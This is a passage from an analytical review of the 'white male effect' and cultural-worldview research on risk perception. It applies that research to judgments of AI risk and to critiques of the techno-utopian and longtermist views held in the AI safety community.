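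AI poses a similar difficulty. Its developers are wealthy and powerful, which might lead conservatives to defend them, but the technology may also upend work, schooling and family life, which conservatives might want to protect.

### Tests on attitudes to AI

Few researchers have used Kahan's scales to study people's views of AI. *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a study of public discussion about ChatGPT, still described culture as understudied in this area. O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues ran the most direct test, reported in *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?* (2023). They questioned 3,524 American adults in two surveys in April and May 2021, before the release of ChatGPT. The surveys used adapted versions of Kahan's items for individualism and egalitarianism, and also measured general aversion to risk and scepticism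 about technology.

Individualists were more supportive of AI, as the theory predicts. But egalitarians were also more supportive, which reverses the usual result for new technologies. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues suggested that egalitarians might expect automated systems to weaken unfair hierarchies, for example by replacing a prejudiced official. If so, a person's worldview affects their judgment through what they think the technology represents, and that can change. Someone who hopes an algorithm will be fairer than a loan officer may think differently after reading about a biased algorithm.

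Adding the four values raised the share of variation explained in people's views of AI's benefit to society from 11% to 26%. Two of the four are general attitudes to risk and technology, so the increase does not show how much individualism and egalitarianism contributed. The researchers analysed these two worldviews separately and did not test whether a white male effect on AI depends on their combination. They asked about benefits, use and regulation, which are closer to risk acceptance than to risk perception.

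The second survey covered 425 students finishing a graduate AI course at Georgia Tech, most of whom already worked in computing. They were about half a standard deviation less individualist than the public and a quarter of a standard deviation more egalitarian, yet they were more confident that AI would benefit society, by 0.82 points on a five-point scale. They were 81% male but only 41% white. Few worked directly on AI and none were surveyed as executives, but their answers show that technical workers can be enthusiastic about AI without being hierarchical individualists.

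The political pattern for AI also differs from the one for climate change. Castelo and Ward (2021), in *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence*, asked 400 online participants how risky it was to rely on AI for medical diagnosis, for driverless cars and in general. Socially conservative participants saw more risk in using AI for diagnosis and driving, but not clearly in AI in general. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026) lists conservatives among the groups that earlier surveys found more apprehensive about AI.

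After controlling for conservatism, Castelo and Ward still found that women saw more risk than men, by 7 to 11 points on a 100-point scale. This is hard to reconcile with the political version of the worldview explanation. If the gap arose because conservative men dismiss danger, it should shrink or reverse for a technology that conservatives distrust. The worldviews Kahan measures might still explain the gap, because individualism differs from social conservatism, but Castelo and Ward did not measure them.

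The politics of AI may also be unsettled. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) concluded from a national survey that AI is "not a polarized issue", although Democrats and Republicans differed in their trust in scientists. But PsyPost's *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* describes a study in which voters had begun to divide over AI along party lines. Both findings are compatible with Kahan's theory, in which a technology divides people only once they associate it with one side's way of life.

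*Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026), the newest and largest study of values and AI, analysed World Values Survey answers from 40,960 people in 24 national samples about whether AI is good or bad for humanity. General optimism about science and technology was the strongest predictor of a favourable answer across the whole sample and among the leading predictors in every country. Part of this link is built in, because AI is a technology.

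Flanders and Nungsari also sorted respondents into eleven groups with similar values, without using their views on AI. Favourable opinion of AI ranged only from 49.1% to 62.2% across the groups, and most of the disagreement was between people in the same group. Some values had opposite associations with opinion of AI in different groups. Secular reasoning, for example, went with a better opinion in one group and, less certainly, a worse one in another. The study did not use Kahan's scales, but its results give little reason to expect one worldview to predict attitudes to AI everywhere.

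### Values, demographics and who gets hired

If worldview produces the gap, an AI company could hire people of different races and sexes without changing its risk judgments much. The 2004 averages for environmental risk suggest that replacing a hierarchical individualist white man with a white woman who has the same values would raise the expected score by 0.29 points. Replacing him with an egalitarian communitarian white man would raise it by 0.62, about twice as much.

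The same table supports the argument less well on race. A Black woman with hierarchical individualist values would be expected to score 0.70 points higher than the white man she replaced, although that average comes from only about 28 women. Hiring for demographic diversity can also change a company's values indirectly. A company that recruited Black Americans at random would bring in mostly egalitarians. But companies do not recruit at random, and one that favours applicants who share its outlook could become more diverse in race and sex while its values stayed the same.

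These calculations assume that worldviews affect judgments of AI as they affect judgments of pollution, but the 2021 results for egalitarians suggest otherwise. Selecting AI decision makers for egalitarian values might even produce a group more enthusiastic about AI. The general mechanism may apply to AI better than the worldview scales do. A person of any race, sex or politics who has earned respect by building advanced AI has a reason to doubt evidence that building it is dangerous. By analogy with the business taxes, such a person might also worry more than others about strict regulation or about falling behind a competitor. Someone who has earned respect by warning about AI has the opposite motive, and may be too quick to believe a frightening result.

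Kahan and colleagues thought that giving people more facts would do little to change their minds when their standing was at stake. They recommended presenting evidence so that people could accept it without betraying their group, and cited anti-smoking campaigns that had appealed to smokers' own values. An engineer who takes pride in careful work may more readily accept a finding that a model is unsafe if it is presented as a fault to fix than as proof that no decent person would build such models.

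## The case that the effect is small, local or overread

Few sceptics deny that white men in American surveys give lower average risk ratings than other people. Some argue that these differences are small and do not appear everywhere, while others doubt Kahan's explanation of them.

### How much worldview explains

Lennart Sjöberg, a psychologist at the Stockholm School of Economics, argued that cultural worldviews predict too little to count as an explanation of perceived risk. In *World Views, Political Attitudes and Risk Perception*, Sjöberg (1998) reported that Dake's worldview scales explained only about 5% of the variation in perceived risk in mainly European surveys. Some supporters of the worldview explanation blamed measurement error in the scales, which weakens correlations, but when Sjöberg corrected for it the figure rose to 7%. Brenot, Bonnefous and Marris (1998), in *Testing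 the Cultural Theory of Risk in France*, found that worldviews explained at most 6% of the variation in how 1,022 French adults judged 20 risks.

Dake had designed his scales for Americans, so they might have worked less well in Europe. To check, Sjöberg gave the original version to 141 members of a church organisation in Fresno, California. They rated 36 problems facing society, such as inflation and racial injustice, and 51 technological and environmental risks. The table shows the average share of variation that each set of predictors explained.

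| Predictors | Problems facing society | Risks |
|---|---|---|
| Dake's worldview scales | 9.3% | 3.4% |
| Political attitudes | 7.1% | 2.7% |
| Trust, general dissatisfaction and a tendency to give high ratings | 35.7% | 47.9% |
| The same three, plus the worldview scales | 39.5% | 48.7% |

Even the 3.4% may overstate how much the theory explains. In a sample of 141, three scales unrelated to risk would explain about 2% of the variation by chance, and Sjöberg doesn't mention adjusting for this. He concluded that cultural theory "simply is wrong".

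Someone who thinks worldviews affect risk judgments can fairly object to the third row. Sjöberg measured the tendency to give high ratings by averaging each person's ratings of the other hazards, so he was largely using people's ratings of some hazards to predict their ratings of another. If a worldview made someone see more danger in every hazard, that average would already include the worldview's effect.

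Sjöberg also predicted each rating separately, while Flynn and Kahan averaged many ratings first, which removes much of the noise. If a trait explains 4% of the variation in each of 25 ratings, and any two ratings correlate at .3, it explains about 12% of the variation in their average. A trait can therefore explain little of the variation in ratings of single hazards but more of the variation in their average, although 12% would still leave most of the disagreement unexplained.

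The Fresno results reproduced the pattern of correlations Dake had reported about 15 years earlier, so the associations are unlikely to be flukes. Sjöberg complained that other researchers had exaggerated them. Dake had left out the correlations that were not statistically significant. Ellen Peters and Paul Slovic had described egalitarianism as "strongly related" to concerns about technology, although the four correlations were −.22, −.10, −.01 and .02.

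British researchers viewed cultural theory more favourably, though their figures were similarly weak. *A Quantitative Test of the Cultural Theory of Risk Perceptions* (Marris, Langford and O'Riordan, 1998) compared worldviews with the psychometric approach, which predicts perceived risk from qualities that people see in a hazard, such as how dreadful it seems. Among 129 residents of Norwich, those qualities explained far more of the variation in perceived risk than worldviews did. But calling a hazard dreadful is already close to calling it risky. Sjöberg himself granted that worldviews, such as opinions about equality, have the advantage of being more distinct from the risk judgments they are meant to explain. He reports that Marris and her co-workers thought the overall pattern supported cultural theory, even though worldviews explained only about 5% of the variation.

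The largest body of evidence on the effect's size comes from *Cultural worldviews and environmental risk perceptions* (Xue, Hine and colleagues, 2014), a meta-analysis that pooled 67 results from earlier studies, covering 15,660 people. Egalitarianism correlated with perceived environmental risk at .25, hierarchy at −.18 and individualism at −.17. Squaring these correlations gives the share of variation in perceived risk that each worldview explains on its own, which is about 6% for egalitarianism and 3% for each of the others. Xue and colleagues called the effects "quite modest" and found that they varied with the hazard, the questionnaire and the country.

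A correlation of .25 is still noticeable in a large group. If both traits follow a bell curve, about 58% of people in the more egalitarian half of the population will also be in the more worried half, compared with 42% of the less egalitarian half. Now suppose that an AI company's executives were two standard deviations more individualist than the public, which would put the typical executive above about 98% of people. With a correlation of −.17, their expected rating of environmental risk would be about a third of a standard deviation below average, which is a real difference but a small one for such an extreme group.

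Sjöberg acknowledged one contrary result, from a study of elites. In 1987 the political scientists Stanley Rothman and Robert Lichter found that two ideological scales explained more than 40% of the variation in how leaders in fields from the military to the media saw the risk of nuclear power. Sjöberg thought these leaders probably disagreed among themselves more than the public does, and that the questions about risk may have resembled political questions. In Fresno, political attitudes explained only 4.9% of the variation in concern about nuclear energy. Still, the elite result is a reason not to assume that worldviews matter as little among powerful people as among churchgoers.

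### The missing gap in Sweden

If the gap came from something about men in general, it should appear in other rich countries. Olofsson and Rashid (2011), in *The White (Male) Effect and Risk Perception*, looked for it in a winter 2005 national survey of 1,472 people in Sweden. They found no significant difference between men and women, but people with foreign backgrounds perceived more risk than native Swedes.

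Olofsson and Rashid attributed the lack of a sex gap to Sweden's relative equality between the sexes. They saw foreign background as a marker of discrimination, and suggested replacing the term "white male effect" with "societal inequality effect". Their account would preserve the status explanation but limit the American pattern to societies with similar inequality. Women should see about as much risk as men do where they have nearly the same security and power.

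Evidence from Sweden alone cannot establish that equality is the cause, because Sweden also differs from the United States in health care, crime and politics. Satterfield and colleagues found that feeling vulnerable accounted for only about a seventh of the difference in risk judgments between American men and women, so greater equality would have to work mainly through something their questions did not measure.

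Later Swedish results also complicate the claim that men and women agree. Olofsson and Öhman (2015), in *Vulnerability, values and heterogeneity*, used two national surveys from 2005 to 2008 and separated different types of risk. Men rated known risks and dreaded risks lower than women did, but rated controlled risks higher. Opposite differences like these can cancel out when a study averages ratings across many hazards, so it may find no gap even when men and women disagree about several of them. Olofsson and Öhman still concluded that gender matters less in Sweden than in the American studies.

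The Swedish evidence is good reason to doubt that the American gap is universal, but it is less convincing as evidence that equality removes the gap. An AI executive who grew up outside the United States may come from a population where the gap is different or absent.

### Low ratings from men who are not white

Despite the name "white male effect", some other groups of men also give low risk ratings. The psychologist Christina Palmer found in 2003 that Taiwanese-American men rated risks low, and Asian men in the 1997–98 national survey rated several hazards lower than white men did. Kahan and colleagues acknowledged both studies before setting out their own theory.

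Whiteness does not easily explain these findings. Status or worldview might explain them better, because Asian-American men might also be secure or value individual achievement. Supporters of those explanations would need to measure these traits in the same men to show that they account for the low ratings. An AI company that replaced some of its white male researchers with Asian-American men would become more diverse, but its researchers might see no more risk than before.

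Rivers, Arvai and Slovic (2010), in *Beyond a Simple Case of Black and White*, noted that comparisons of white people with minorities usually treat minority communities as if their members all agreed. They looked for a counterpart to the white male effect among African Americans and concluded that one exists, though not in the form they had expected. According to Grear (2010), in *Beyond Black and White*, they first picked out Black men who, like the low-rating white men in earlier studies, trusted experts and authorities, had above-average education and were politically conservative. These men did not share the white men's low ratings, but Black men in general rated environmental and health risks lower than Black women did.

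Education, trust in authority, a sense of control and political orientation did not correlate with perceived risk among these Black respondents. The status explanation relies on those traits, so it may describe white Americans better than it describes Black Americans. Similarly, worldview made little difference to how Black respondents saw environmental risk in Kahan's own survey.

The 403 respondents answered recruitment announcements in Ohio, North Carolina, Maryland, Kentucky and elsewhere. They were not a random sample, so the study is weak evidence of how common any view is among Black Americans. It is better evidence that the familiar profile of men who rate risks as low does not automatically carry over from one group to another.

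### Do the worldview scales measure anything separate?

Sander van der Linden, a psychologist at the University of Cambridge, objected in 2016 that the worldview scales measure the same attitudes they are meant to explain. For example, someone who agrees that "the government interferes far too much in our everyday lives" scores as an individualist. That person will probably also resist claims that pollution is dangerous, because such claims usually lead to more regulation. The correlation between worldview and perceived risk may show only that people give similar answers to similar questions.

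Sjöberg's data give the objection some support. In Fresno, egalitarianism correlated at .59 with concern about racial injustice and at .57 with concern about poverty and unemployment, but at only .29 with concern about nuclear energy. The scales predicted best where the subject was most closely related to equality. In the British edition of Dake's questionnaire, agreeing that racial discrimination is a serious problem raises a respondent's egalitarianism score.

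Kahan had answered a version of this objection in a 2011 post for the Cultural Cognition Project. He wrote that the items are only indicators of an underlying disposition that nobody can observe directly. A thermometer reading similarly indicates a fever without causing it. On this view, it does not matter that an item sounds political, as long as the answers form a consistent pattern.

That reply explains why the items need not cause anything, but the items and outcomes still overlap. An indicator and an outcome that are both about regulation will correlate even when no deeper disposition connects them. The reply works best for outcomes that share little with the items, such as the danger of a chemical, but Sjöberg found the weakest relationships for those outcomes.

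A related complaint is that the scales just measure ordinary political views. Sjöberg calculated how strongly each of his 36 problems correlated with individualism and with a scale of support for liberal policies. The two sets of correlations had a correlation of −.98 with each other. He concluded that Dake's scales are "a variation on familiar themes".

Kahan replied to this complaint in another post for the Cultural Cognition Project, arguing that worldviews predict people's opinions whether or not they follow politics closely, while labels such as "liberal" do so only for those who do. *Cultural Orientation of Mass Political Opinion*, a national survey of 1,843 people, supports him. Worldviews predicted attitudes to gun control, the environment, capital punishment and gay marriage after controls for politics and demographics, even among people with little political knowledge. But the survey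 measured attitudes to policy, which are closer than judgments of danger to the wording of the worldview scales.

Johnson, Swedlow and Mayorga (2020) tested both Dake's kind of worldview scale and Kahan's against judgments of risk. The items did not group together in the way either theory requires, and they predicted perceived risk only modestly, though somewhat better among people who knew more about politics. Worldviews may still predict perceived risk better than party labels do among people who know little about politics, but neither set of scales measures worldviews precisely.

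### The gun control experiment

Surveys can show that values and perceived risk are correlated, but testing why requires an experiment. In the best-known one, *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2013) tested the numeracy of 1,111 Americans, meaning their ability to reason with numbers. Participants then read the results of an invented study of either a skin cream or a gun control measure.

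*Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* gives the numbers in a form like this:

| | Cities where crime rose | Cities where crime fell | Share where crime rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| With gun control | 223 | 75 | 75% |
| Without gun control | 107 | 21 | 84% |

Participants did not see the last column. Many people compare 223 with 107 and conclude that gun control increases crime. The correct method is to compare proportions, which shows that crime rose in a smaller share of the cities with gun control. Other participants saw the same numbers with the labels swapped, which made "gun control increased crime" the correct answer. This let the researchers compare how people handled the same arithmetic when the answer suited their politics and when it did not.

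More numerate people did better on the skin cream problem. On the gun control problem, numeracy helped people when the correct answer suited their politics but helped little or not at all when it did not. As a result, the most numerate liberals and conservatives disagreed with each other the most. Kahan and his co-authors concluded that people use their skill selectively to protect their group's beliefs, which they called motivated numeracy. If they were right, numeracy would not protect decision makers from bias and might make it worse.

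The first attempts to replicate the result were largely inconclusive. One used 66 students, only 1% of them conservative. The psychologist Mark Brandt, writing for the Cultural Cognition Project, reasonably objected that the sample was too small and uniform to reveal much about numeracy and politics. An independent team did reproduce the effect in Australia. *Interpreting politically-charged numerical information* (Baker, Patel and colleagues, 2020) found that people more often solved a problem correctly when the answer confirmed their politics, but this bias did not depend on their numerical skill.

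Persson, Andersson and colleagues (2021), in *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy*, fixed their analysis plan before running the test so that they could not later choose an analysis that gave the result they wanted. *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* lists the replication among the studies that did not find the effect, while Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, list it among those with mixed results. On either reading, it did not confirm the original finding.

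Stagnaro and his co-authors then ran the test that Kahan's side had asked for. They recruited 2,355 people from a representative American panel, after one of the original researchers confirmed the panel was suitable. Each person saw one of five topics, including gun control and immigration. People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the answer suited their politics. But the estimated benefit of numeracy was almost the same whether or not the answer suited their politics.

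On gun control alone, the bias appeared among the less numerate half of participants but not clearly among the more numerate half, the reverse of the original pattern. Only about 470 people saw that topic, so this reversal could be chance, but the overall result is much harder to dismiss.

Kahan's claim that analytical people are more polarised also draws on surveys. In a 2013 post for the Cultural Cognition Project, he found that the pattern on climate change was not confined to white men. But a survey cannot show that people were protecting an identity, because they may have started with different beliefs, or trusted different sources, and reasoned sensibly from there.

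*Where is the motivation in motivated numeracy?* argues that, even if the original result is real, the process Kahan describes involves motivation to reason but no motivated reasoning. For instance, a person might accept a welcome answer at first glance and do the division only when the first answer is unwelcome. Bias would then affect whether the person checks the answer, but not how they do the arithmetic.

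The 9.3-point bias is what remains of the mechanism, and it shrank only to 8.1 points when Stagnaro and colleagues controlled for people's prior beliefs about the topic. People of every level of numeracy seem to find it somewhat easier to read evidence correctly when it favours their side, which is a weaker claim than the one that made the experiment famous. Van der Linden, Maibach, Cook and colleagues (2017) defend a similar middle position in their letter *Culture versus cognition is a false dilemma*. They argue that identity, knowledge and ordinary mental shortcuts all affect how people see climate change, and that learning more can raise perceived risk even after controls for values.

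### How far men and women overlap

Even a well-established difference between group averages may be a poor guide to individuals. The economist Julie Nelson made this point about the common claim that women are more risk-averse than men. She re-analysed data from 35 studies in economics, finance and decision science. The differences between the sexes were mostly below half a standard deviation, and men's and women's scores generally overlapped by more than 80%. Many of the studies were about gambling or investing, so they concerned risk acceptance more than risk perception.

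Overlap here means the share of the two distributions that coincides. If men's and women's scores follow bell curves of the same width, and their averages are d standard deviations apart, the overlap is:

overlap = 2 × Φ(−d ÷ 2)

Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. For d = 0.2, the formula gives 2 × Φ(−0.1), or 2 × 0.46, which is 92%. The other columns of the table use the same curves and treat women as the group with the higher average perceived risk.

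| Difference between averages | Overlap | Chance that a random woman sees more risk than a random man | Share of men who see less risk than the average woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 standard deviations | 92% | 56% | 58% |
| 0.3 standard deviations | 88% | 58% | 62% |

If women see more risk than men by an average of 0.3 standard deviations, a guess that a woman on a board sees more risk than a man on the same board would be wrong 42% of the time. Asking the two members how much risk they see would be far more informative than knowing their sexes.

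Defenders can reply that a small difference between averages becomes larger at the extremes. With the same 0.3 difference, men are about twice as likely as women to score as low as the lowest 2% of women. If AI companies attract people who see exceptionally little danger, that alone could leave them with many more men than women.

Some of the original gaps were also larger than 0.3 standard deviations. In the 1994 manuscript's counts, 246 of the 616 white men (40%) gave ratings in the low range, compared with 101 of the 659 white women (15%). If the ratings followed two bell curves 0.3 standard deviations apart, with 15% of the women in that range, only about 23% of the men would be in it. Nelson's argument still rules out treating sex as a guide to any one person's judgment, but the difference between white men and white women in that survey was not trivial.

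### The version that survives

The original finding is best supported as a claim about American averages. White men in the United States tend to rate many environmental and technological hazards lower than white women and Black Americans do, though the groups overlap a great deal. The evidence is relatively firm for nuclear power. *Science literacy or value predisposition?*, a meta-analysis of opinion on nuclear energy, found that sex substantially influenced perceived risk, although perceived risk also varied by country and period.

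The evidence does not show that white men everywhere perceive less risk than other people, or that only white men do. Worldview helps explain the gap between white men and other Americans, but the link is too weak to predict what a particular executive thinks. A critic who knows only that an AI company's board is mostly white and male has some reason to suspect that its members see less risk than the American public does, but would learn much more by asking them for their estimates.

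## The case that a futurist worldview distorts how AI risk is judged

The philosopher Toby Ord considers AI the largest contributor to existential risk over the next hundred years. Yet in his book *The Precipice* he supported research towards a safe form of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human mental abilities, and did not recommend delaying or stopping its development. Neither security nor a threatened identity seems to have kept him from seeing the danger.

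In *Democratising Risk* (2021, republished as a book chapter in 2024), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp trace this kind of recommendation to a shared vision of the future, which they call the techno-utopian approach. They were criticising their own field, since Cremer then worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Kemp at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Their argument is about the scholars and funders who study how humanity might end, so applying it to AI decision makers would require separate evidence that those people share the vision.

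### Transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism

The techno-utopian approach combines three beliefs. Transhumanists see value in moving beyond present human biology, for example through much longer lives, greater intelligence or minds that run on computers. Total utilitarians judge an outcome by the sum of wellbeing in it, so they count creating a happy person as a gain. Strong longtermists hold that people should, in at least some situations, choose whatever they expect to be best for the very distant future.

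Together these beliefs make the future look enormously valuable. Cremer and Kemp cite a low estimate of 10¹⁶ future people if humanity stays on Earth. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose early papers founded the field, has suggested that a civilisation spread through space could run 10⁵⁸ happy simulated lives. Adherents then compare choices by expected value, multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability. Even with the low estimate, reducing the chance of extinction by one in a million is worth:

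10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10¹⁰ lives

That is ten billion lives, more than the number of people alive today.

Cremer and Kemp call the approach an "ideal type" and accept that some publications that draw on it do not explicitly support every part. This makes their claim hard to test, because a writer who rejects one of the three beliefs can still count as an example.

### Which outcomes count as catastrophes

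In 2013 Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that threatens the early extinction of intelligent life from Earth or the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". He counts never reaching technological maturity, meaning the highest feasible level of economic productivity and control over nature, as an existential catastrophe. Humanity could therefore suffer one if technology permanently stopped short of that level, even if nobody were killed.

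If ten billion people lived well for the next billion years with roughly today's technology, and each lived for 100 years, there would be 10¹⁷ lives. Cremer and Kemp point out that Bostrom's definition puts such a future in the same class as extinction in a nuclear war, which they think most people would find strange. Being in the same class does not make the two outcomes equally bad, but under total utilitarianism they are nearly so, because 10¹⁷ lives are a negligible fraction of 10⁵⁸.

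Ord's own definition, the destruction of humanity's "longterm potential", is vaguer. He proposes that humanity first make itself safe, then hold a "Long Reflection" on what its potential is. Cremer and Kemp object that nobody can identify threats to humanity's potential without first deciding what it is. They accept that almost nobody would want a nuclear winter, and that extinction is bad on most moral views. Their objection is therefore strong against calling stagnation a catastrophe, but weak against a warning that AI might kill everyone.

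Values can affect the probabilities people give. In February 2026, 59 people attending a summit for leaders in existential risk and AI safety estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The median answer was 25% and the mean was 34%. One respondent did not count a future without present-day humans as disempowerment if humans' considered preferences still had a major influence on it. Another made an exception for deliberately giving power to a successor species that kept many human values. Someone without transhumanist sympathies might count both futures as extinction or disempowerment, and so give a higher probability while expecting the same events.

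Cremer and Kemp also think the approach focuses on the wrong dangers. A speculative hazard that might kill everyone would rank above a disaster that killed hundreds of millions of people but left the distant future intact. They think this gives AI priority over climate change, for which there is far more data, and warn that a field searching for a single hazard that kills everyone "will end up writing science fiction". This part of their argument implies that futurists see too much danger in AI, whereas critics who cite the white male effect worry that AI decision makers see too little.

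### Expecting disaster and building anyway

The techno-utopian approach can lead someone to accept a risk that they themselves consider very large. Let p be the probability that building advanced AI causes extinction, V the value of a technologically mature future, and H the value of a future in which humanity gives up advanced AI permanently. Leaving out all other outcomes, building has the higher expected value when:

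(1 − p) × V > H

Two people who agree on p can still differ in risk acceptance. Suppose both put p at 20%. One thinks a future without advanced AI would be worth only 1% of V. For her, building is worth 0.80 V and halting 0.01 V, so she would favour building until p rose above 99%. The other thinks a long and decent future with today's technology would be worth 90% of V. For him, halting is worth 0.90 V, more than the 0.80 V from building, so he wants to stop.

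By contrast, if the good future would last a billion years, a temporary halt of ten years would give up only one hundred-millionth of it. The halt is worthwhile if it lowers the probability of extinction by more than that. A consistent techno-utopian should therefore be willing to wait decades for AI that is even a little safer, unless waiting brings other dangers, such as a careless rival finishing first.

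Cremer and Kemp argue that the approach often assumes technological determinism, the belief that nobody can stop a powerful technology from arriving. If that is true, the best remaining option is to develop protective technologies before dangerous ones. They reply that governments have stopped technologies before, citing a 1976 convention against hostile weather modification that seems to have curtailed research. However, weather weapons had no large commercial market, so the example is weak evidence of whether governments could stop AI. People with the same values can also disagree about whether a halt is feasible, because that is a factual question.

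Many people who work on AI safety want AI development to slow down. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* (2024) covers about 125 researchers in alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. About two-thirds seemed to support pausing or slowing AI development, but respondents generally disagreed that researchers should avoid alignment work that might also make AI more capable. Some experts interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) thought the safety movement's support for the leading AGI companies was a mistake because it had encouraged a race. So the combination Cremer and Kemp describe exists, but it does not represent the whole field.

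*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models how much existential risk from AI a benevolent planner would tolerate in return for faster economic growth. A planner who cannot reduce the extinction risk to zero may prefer not to develop the technology at all, so putting a high value on growth does not automatically justify building it.

Other enthusiasts want to build quickly for reasons that have little to do with the distant future. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) criticises companies and investors for presenting AGI as an ethical obligation. It quotes the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and calls his position longtermist. But Andreessen's examples were car crashes, pandemics and wartime friendly fire, which kill people today. People who hope technology will transform the future can have very different reasons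 for building AI and very different estimates of its danger.

### How many people share the worldview

Cremer and Kemp claim that the techno-utopian approach does not represent what most people believe, but their evidence is thin. They cite a survey in which 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of moral theories that includes utilitarianism, and reason that there must be even fewer total utilitarians. For transhumanism, they cite a 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association. Of the 760 respondents, 90% were male, and the respondents' median age was in the early thirties.

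The 2007 survey is almost two decades old and covers only the members of one association. It cannot show how many other people would accept transhumanist ideas, and Cremer and Kemp say that number is unknown. Their claim is still plausible, because few people are likely to hold all three beliefs, but the public was not asked about all three in any of these surveys.

There is better evidence on effective altruism, a movement that seeks to do the most good and has supplied much of the money and staff for AI safety. Pedersen and Moss analysed about 1,850 responses in *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization*. Respondents were neutral on average about whether effects on the very long-term future are the most important consideration in doing good, but they split into two opposing camps. They were mildly sceptical that most of the future's expected value will come from digital minds. In the smaller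 AE Studio survey of about 250 effective altruists, only about a quarter agreed that longtermist causes should be the movement's main focus.

A commenter on *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* objected that such averages hide a difference between committed and casual members. Pedersen and Moss's figures support this: highly engaged respondents would give 38.9% of the movement's resources to longtermist causes, compared with 29.7% among the less engaged. The people most likely to run organisations may therefore be closer to the techno-utopian approach than members as a whole.

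Pedersen and Moss also found that respondents who endorsed longtermism or the importance of digital minds tended to give AI risk a higher priority. These moderate associations are the most direct evidence for Cremer and Kemp's suggestion that futurist values accompany concern about AI, but they don't show whether the values or the concern came first. Priority also differs from perceived risk, since someone might prioritize AI because few other people are working on it. And a person who expects dangerous AI within ten years can worry about it for the sake of people already alive, without endorsing longtermism.

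### A largely white and male community that fears AI

More recent surveys confirm that the people around existential risk and AI safety are still mostly men, and mostly white where race is known. The table includes users of LessWrong, an online forum where people have long discussed AI risk, from its *2022 Survey Results*. It also includes applicants to a research fellowship in AI safety, from MATS's *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?*

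| Group | Year | Respondents | Women | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Transhumanist Association | 2007 | 760 | at most 10% | – |
| LessWrong users | 2022 | about 180 | 11.5% | 82.7% |
| Effective altruists | 2024 | 2,078 | 26.3% | 75.0% |
| Alignment researchers | 2024 | about 125 | about 10% | – |
| MATS applicants who gave their gender | 2026 | 1,373 | 31.3% | – |

The percentages are rough because all of these people chose to respond or apply, and nobody knows the true membership of these communities. Newcomers seem to be more mixed by gender. Women made up 24% of MATS applicants three cohorts before the 2026 one, and men and women were about equally likely to meet the mentors' standard. Senior people were more often men, and in the winter of 2023–24 MATS had about twelve male mentors for every female one.

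A community made up largely of white men has spent years warning that AI might kill everyone, which is hard to reconcile with the expectation that white men see little danger in AI. About 70% of the effective altruists surveyed in 2024 called AI risk a top or near-top priority. Identifying as a man was associated with giving slightly more resources to longtermist causes, which included global catastrophic risks.

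The surveys do not refute the white male effect, because people who worry about AI are more likely to join a community concerned with it. Suppose that 1% of men and 2% of women were deeply worried about AI, but worried men were five times as likely to hear about the community and join. Men would outnumber women in it by five to two, even though women were twice as likely to be worried. The surveys are therefore compatible with Castelo and Ward's finding that women in the general population saw more risk in AI than men did.

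The status explanation is harder to defend. Nearly 80% of the effective altruists who named a university had attended one ranked in the world's top 200, so few of them are likely to be powerless outsiders. Its defenders can reply that education is not the same as control over AI, and that extinction threatens secure people too. But working close to the technology has not reassured all the researchers in AE Studio's sample, which included some at OpenAI and Anthropic. Among its alignment researchers, 18% said they were leading or helping to lead an alignment organisation.

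Kahan's worldview explanation fits better, because it attributes the low ratings mainly to white men with hierarchical and individualist values. Only 4.5% of the effective altruists surveyed in 2024 placed themselves on the political right, and AE Studio found four self-described conservatives among the alignment researchers it surveyed. Kahan's theory is quite consistent with left-leaning white men fearing a powerful industry's products.

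The theory does less to explain why these people worry about AI in particular. In Kahan's surveys, egalitarians were especially concerned about the environment, but respondents to the 2024 survey gave climate change a much lower priority than AI. Women and non-binary respondents gave climate change a higher priority than men did, a familiar difference that did not appear for AI. AE Studio also found that effective altruists and alignment researchers scored above the general population on neuroticism, a tendency to feel negative emotions such as anxiety. Temperament, the community's arguments and its futurist ideas might all contribute, and the surveys cannot separate their effects.

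### Replies to Cremer and Kemp

People with unusual values can still estimate probabilities correctly. An astronomer who dreams of settling Mars, for example, can calculate whether an asteroid will hit the Earth. Cremer and Kemp concede a version of this point when they write that representativeness "says nothing" about whether the approach's philosophical beliefs are right. Their better argument is that researchers have no theory for AI comparable to the orbital mechanics that astronomers use. When an estimate depends on speculation about systems that nobody has built, the researcher's preferences and imagination can influence it more. That is a reason to distrust the estimate's precision, but it does not show whether the estimate is too high or too low.

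Longtermists may have a motive to keep their estimates of AI risk high. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that many longtermists name AI as the leading existential risk of this century, so doubts about the arguments for that risk may weaken the case for longtermism. By Kahan's reasoning, people who have built careers and friendships around longtermism would find such doubts unwelcome. This is an inference from his theory, which none of these studies tested on longtermists.

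In another reply, one reader of the paper defended the lack of representativeness by arguing that every moral community does best, by its own standards, if it has extra influence over what it cares about most. People with many different moral views care about schools, hospitals and parks, but strong longtermists care about existential risk far more than most people do. On this view, longtermists can lead a small research field while other people lead everything else, and nobody loses. The reader added that ordinary democracy is also unrepresentative in one respect, because future generations have no vote.

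The weakness of this arrangement is that other people have to live with the results. Bostrom, for example, has discussed extensive surveillance to protect against dangerous technologies, and people who value privacy would lose a great deal if a government adopted it. The reader answered that longtermists cannot impose such a policy alone, because democratic lawmaking involves many other groups. That answer is reasonable for a research field but much weaker for an AI company, whose executives can release a model without asking a legislature.

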